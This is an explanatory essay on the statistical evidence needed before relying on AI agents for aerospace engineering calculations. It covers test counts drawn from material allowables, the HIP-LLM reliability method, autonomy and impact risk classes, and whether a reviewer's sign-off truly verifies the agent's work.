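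The numbers 29 and 299 are familiar to aircraft engineers from material strength tests. Designers can't rely on a material's average strength, because half the material might be weaker. They use allowables, which are values that most of the material will exceed. A B-basis allowable is a strength that at least 90% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. For an A-basis allowable the share is 99%, and designers use it where the failure of a single part would cause the loss of the structure.

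One way to set a B-basis value is to test 29 specimens and take the strength of the weakest. Suppose it yields at 262 MPa. If more than 10% of the material were weaker than that, the chance that all 29 specimens would be at least that strong would be below 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. By the same reasoning, an A-basis value requires 299 specimens. The calculation for the agent is the same, with "passes the task" in place of "stronger than 262 MPa".

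An allowable applies only to the alloy, heat treatment, thickness and manufacturing process that were tested. Strength data for aluminium 6061 in the T6 condition don't cover T4. Similarly, 299 passes cover only the model version, prompts, tools, procedure and kind of task used in the test. Pradas Gómez and colleagues require repeated runs "proportionate to risk" without setting a number. The expert at GKN could read the full logs of ten runs, but reading 299 logs every time a supplier retires a model would be a lot of work. In practice, a program would have to do most of the grading, and the bound would then apply to passing the program's checks.

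The analogy is also weaker because a pass, unlike a strength measurement, doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. Engineers can fit a distribution to measured strengths and often manage with fewer specimens. Recording the size of each error would help with rounding, but probably not with missed unit conversions, where the result is either accurate or wrong by a factor of 4.4.

### From a test score to a forecast

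A company's real work is a mix of tasks, and it needs to know how the agent will do on the next batch. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, offer a method for this called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as

R(n, π) = the probability that the next n tasks all succeed

where π is the operational profile, the mix of tasks that users actually bring. A benchmark average has its own mix, which may be nothing like the user's.

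In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' test data, the expected success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, got 44% and 49% on two sets of coding tasks and 89% and 82% on two sets of reading tasks, an unweighted average of 66%. The researchers weighted the sets by size, so coding made up only 15% of the work and the expected success rate was about 80%. For a user whose work is 90% coding, it would be about 52%. They acknowledge that their weights are stand-ins, and a company would have to build its own task profile from its logs.

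HIP-LLM groups related kinds of task into domains and uses results for one kind to inform the estimate for another. Suppose results across a domain suggest a 90% success rate, and the method gives this the weight of 20 earlier trials, 18 of them successful. If the agent then succeeds in 2 of 4 trials on bearing fits, the estimate for bearing fits is (18 + 2)/(20 + 4) = 83%. If it succeeds in 200 of 400, the estimate is (18 + 200)/(20 + 400) = 52%, because the direct evidence now outweighs the rest. The full method also treats the 90% and the 20 as uncertain and updates them using the data.

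The "imprecise" in HIP-LLM's name refers to the prior, the assumption about reliability that Bayesian methods need before the test. Engineers may reasonably disagree about this assumption, so HIP-LLM uses a range of priors and reports the range of results. The paper also describes a simpler version for a single task, which shows how the choice of prior affects the result. In this version the prior works like a few imaginary earlier trials, and the table gives the chance that the next ten runs all pass.

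| Imaginary earlier trials | After 10 real passes | After 299 real passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 3 failures | 16% | 91% |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 52% | 97% |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | 57% | 97% |

The forecast depends heavily on the engineer's prior beliefs after ten passed tests, but hardly at all after 299. A benchmark average would be 100% in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

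For a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10, the paper's example gives a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the estimated chance of heads, but its formula and priors give 0.29 to 0.43. The paper also describes Claude Haiku 3.5 as the least reliable of four models on one of the reading sets, but Haiku had the highest score on that set, 85.9%. These errors are a reason not to rely on the paper's ranking of models, but they don't affect its definition of reliability or its case for using a range of priors.

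A more important limit for engineering agents is that HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a new session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude long workflows in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Reliability engineers already avoid part of this problem for control software by treating a whole job as one trial. GKN could count each complete load preparation as one trial, so long as the agent kept no memory between jobs. The method also assumes that the company can tell success from failure, which is doubtful where the checker has gaps, as it did in *Done Is Not Correct*.

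### How much evidence a use needs

A 1% failure rate might be fine for meeting notes and unacceptable for engine loads. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* proposes a framework for making this distinction before anyone chooses a test. It has four levels of autonomy:

- Assisted: the model improves what the user supplies.
- Guided: the model makes suggestions, and the user approves each one.
- Supervised: the model does the task while a person monitors it.
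- Fully automated: people use the output without review.

The framework combines these with an impact rating of low, medium or high, based on the harm a wrong output could do. Each combination falls into one of four risk classes: minimal, low, medium or high. Minimal-risk uses need only ordinary quality management. High-risk uses need comprehensive validation, a fallback and an assurance process similar to a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

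For example, the framework gives a low risk rating to a tool that reviews written requirements and suggests better wording. The tool is guided, because the user approves every change, and its impact is medium, because a bad requirement can affect later work. An agent like GKN's would probably be supervised and have high impact. Under the written descriptions, its risk could be medium, because an engineer can still check the output, or high, because the output directly affects a strength check.

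Unlike a benchmark average, this framework rates the same model differently for different jobs. It doesn't set a required pass rate, though, and its developers say it can't yet measure how mature an application is. A company could set its own thresholds, for example by requiring 29 passes for medium risk and 299 for high risk.

The framework also leaves out how often people use the tool. Its risk matrix includes only impact and autonomy, which its developers compare to severity and controllability in vehicle safety standards. Those standards also include exposure, which the developers interpret as the scale of use. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that does ten jobs a year will make a mistake about once a decade, while one that does 10,000 will make about a hundred mistakes a year. The framework puts both in the same class if their impact and autonomy are the same.

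The low risk rating for the requirements tool seems too generous. It rests on the claim that user approval means deviations are "detected immediately", but the same paper warns that engineers may adopt outputs without enough checking and may lose some of their knowledge through continuous use. If so, the step from supervised to guided lowers the risk less than the matrix implies.

### What a signature adds

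Under the tool standards, a tool does not need to be qualified if its output is fully and independently verified. Many engineers would say this statistical evidence is unnecessary because a qualified person signs off every design. But a signature shows only that someone approved the result, and whether it counts as verification depends on what that person did before signing.

For the bearing housing, the reviewer would have to be able to do all of the following without relying on the model's answer:

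- find the current drawings and read the three sizes and tolerances from them
- find the required limits on the gap and confirm that they suit the running temperature
- decide whether the job calls for the worst-case or the root-sum-square method
- recompute the gap and compare it with the limits

Checking the output for three parts takes a few minutes. To check GKN's loads, the reviewer would need the manufacturer's original delivery and instruction, the expected ratios between input and output forces, and a second way of selecting the load cases. If any of these is missing, or there are too many numbers to check, part of the output goes unverified and the company is relying on the model for that part.

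In that case, the evidence about the reviewer matters as much as the evidence about the agent. If the agent fails at rate f and the reviewer misses a share m of its failures, the share of jobs with an unnoticed error is

f × m

Suppose the company wants at most 1% of outputs to be failures that the reviewer misses. After ten passes, the failure rate f could be as high as 26%, so the reviewer would have to catch at least 96% of failures. After 29 passes, f could be as high as about 10%, and catching 90% would be enough.

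The company can test the reviewer with planted errors and the same formula. Catching 29 planted errors in a row supports a catch rate of at least 90%. Together with 29 straight passes by the agent, that supports an unnoticed-error rate of at most about 1%. This takes 58 trials instead of the 299 that the agent would need alone, but the confidence is at least 90% instead of 95% because both bounds have to hold. The bigger uncertainty is that reviewers may catch the agent's real mistakes less often than planted ones, since a model's mistakes tend to come with fluent explanations and planted errors may stand out.

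Responsibility stays with people and companies however well the agent performs. The FAA circular states that it is "your responsibility to perform the planned activities" and produce the evidence, addressing applicants for approval. A company can buy a tool with a ready-made qualification package, but the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that users must still establish that it suits their environment.

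The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents that were not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer has a good case for meeting that standard if they approve the agent's plan, can inspect each step and can redo the important calculations, but not if they receive a finished report and have no time to look at the inputs.

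EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. For a design office, that means comparing the time a proper check takes with the time the reviewer has. If recomputing a job takes 40 minutes and the agent delivers 30 jobs a day, checking them all would take one reviewer 20 hours a day. The company would have to hire more reviewers, automate part of the check or slow the agent down, because otherwise the person who signs would be taking responsibility for work that nobody has verified.
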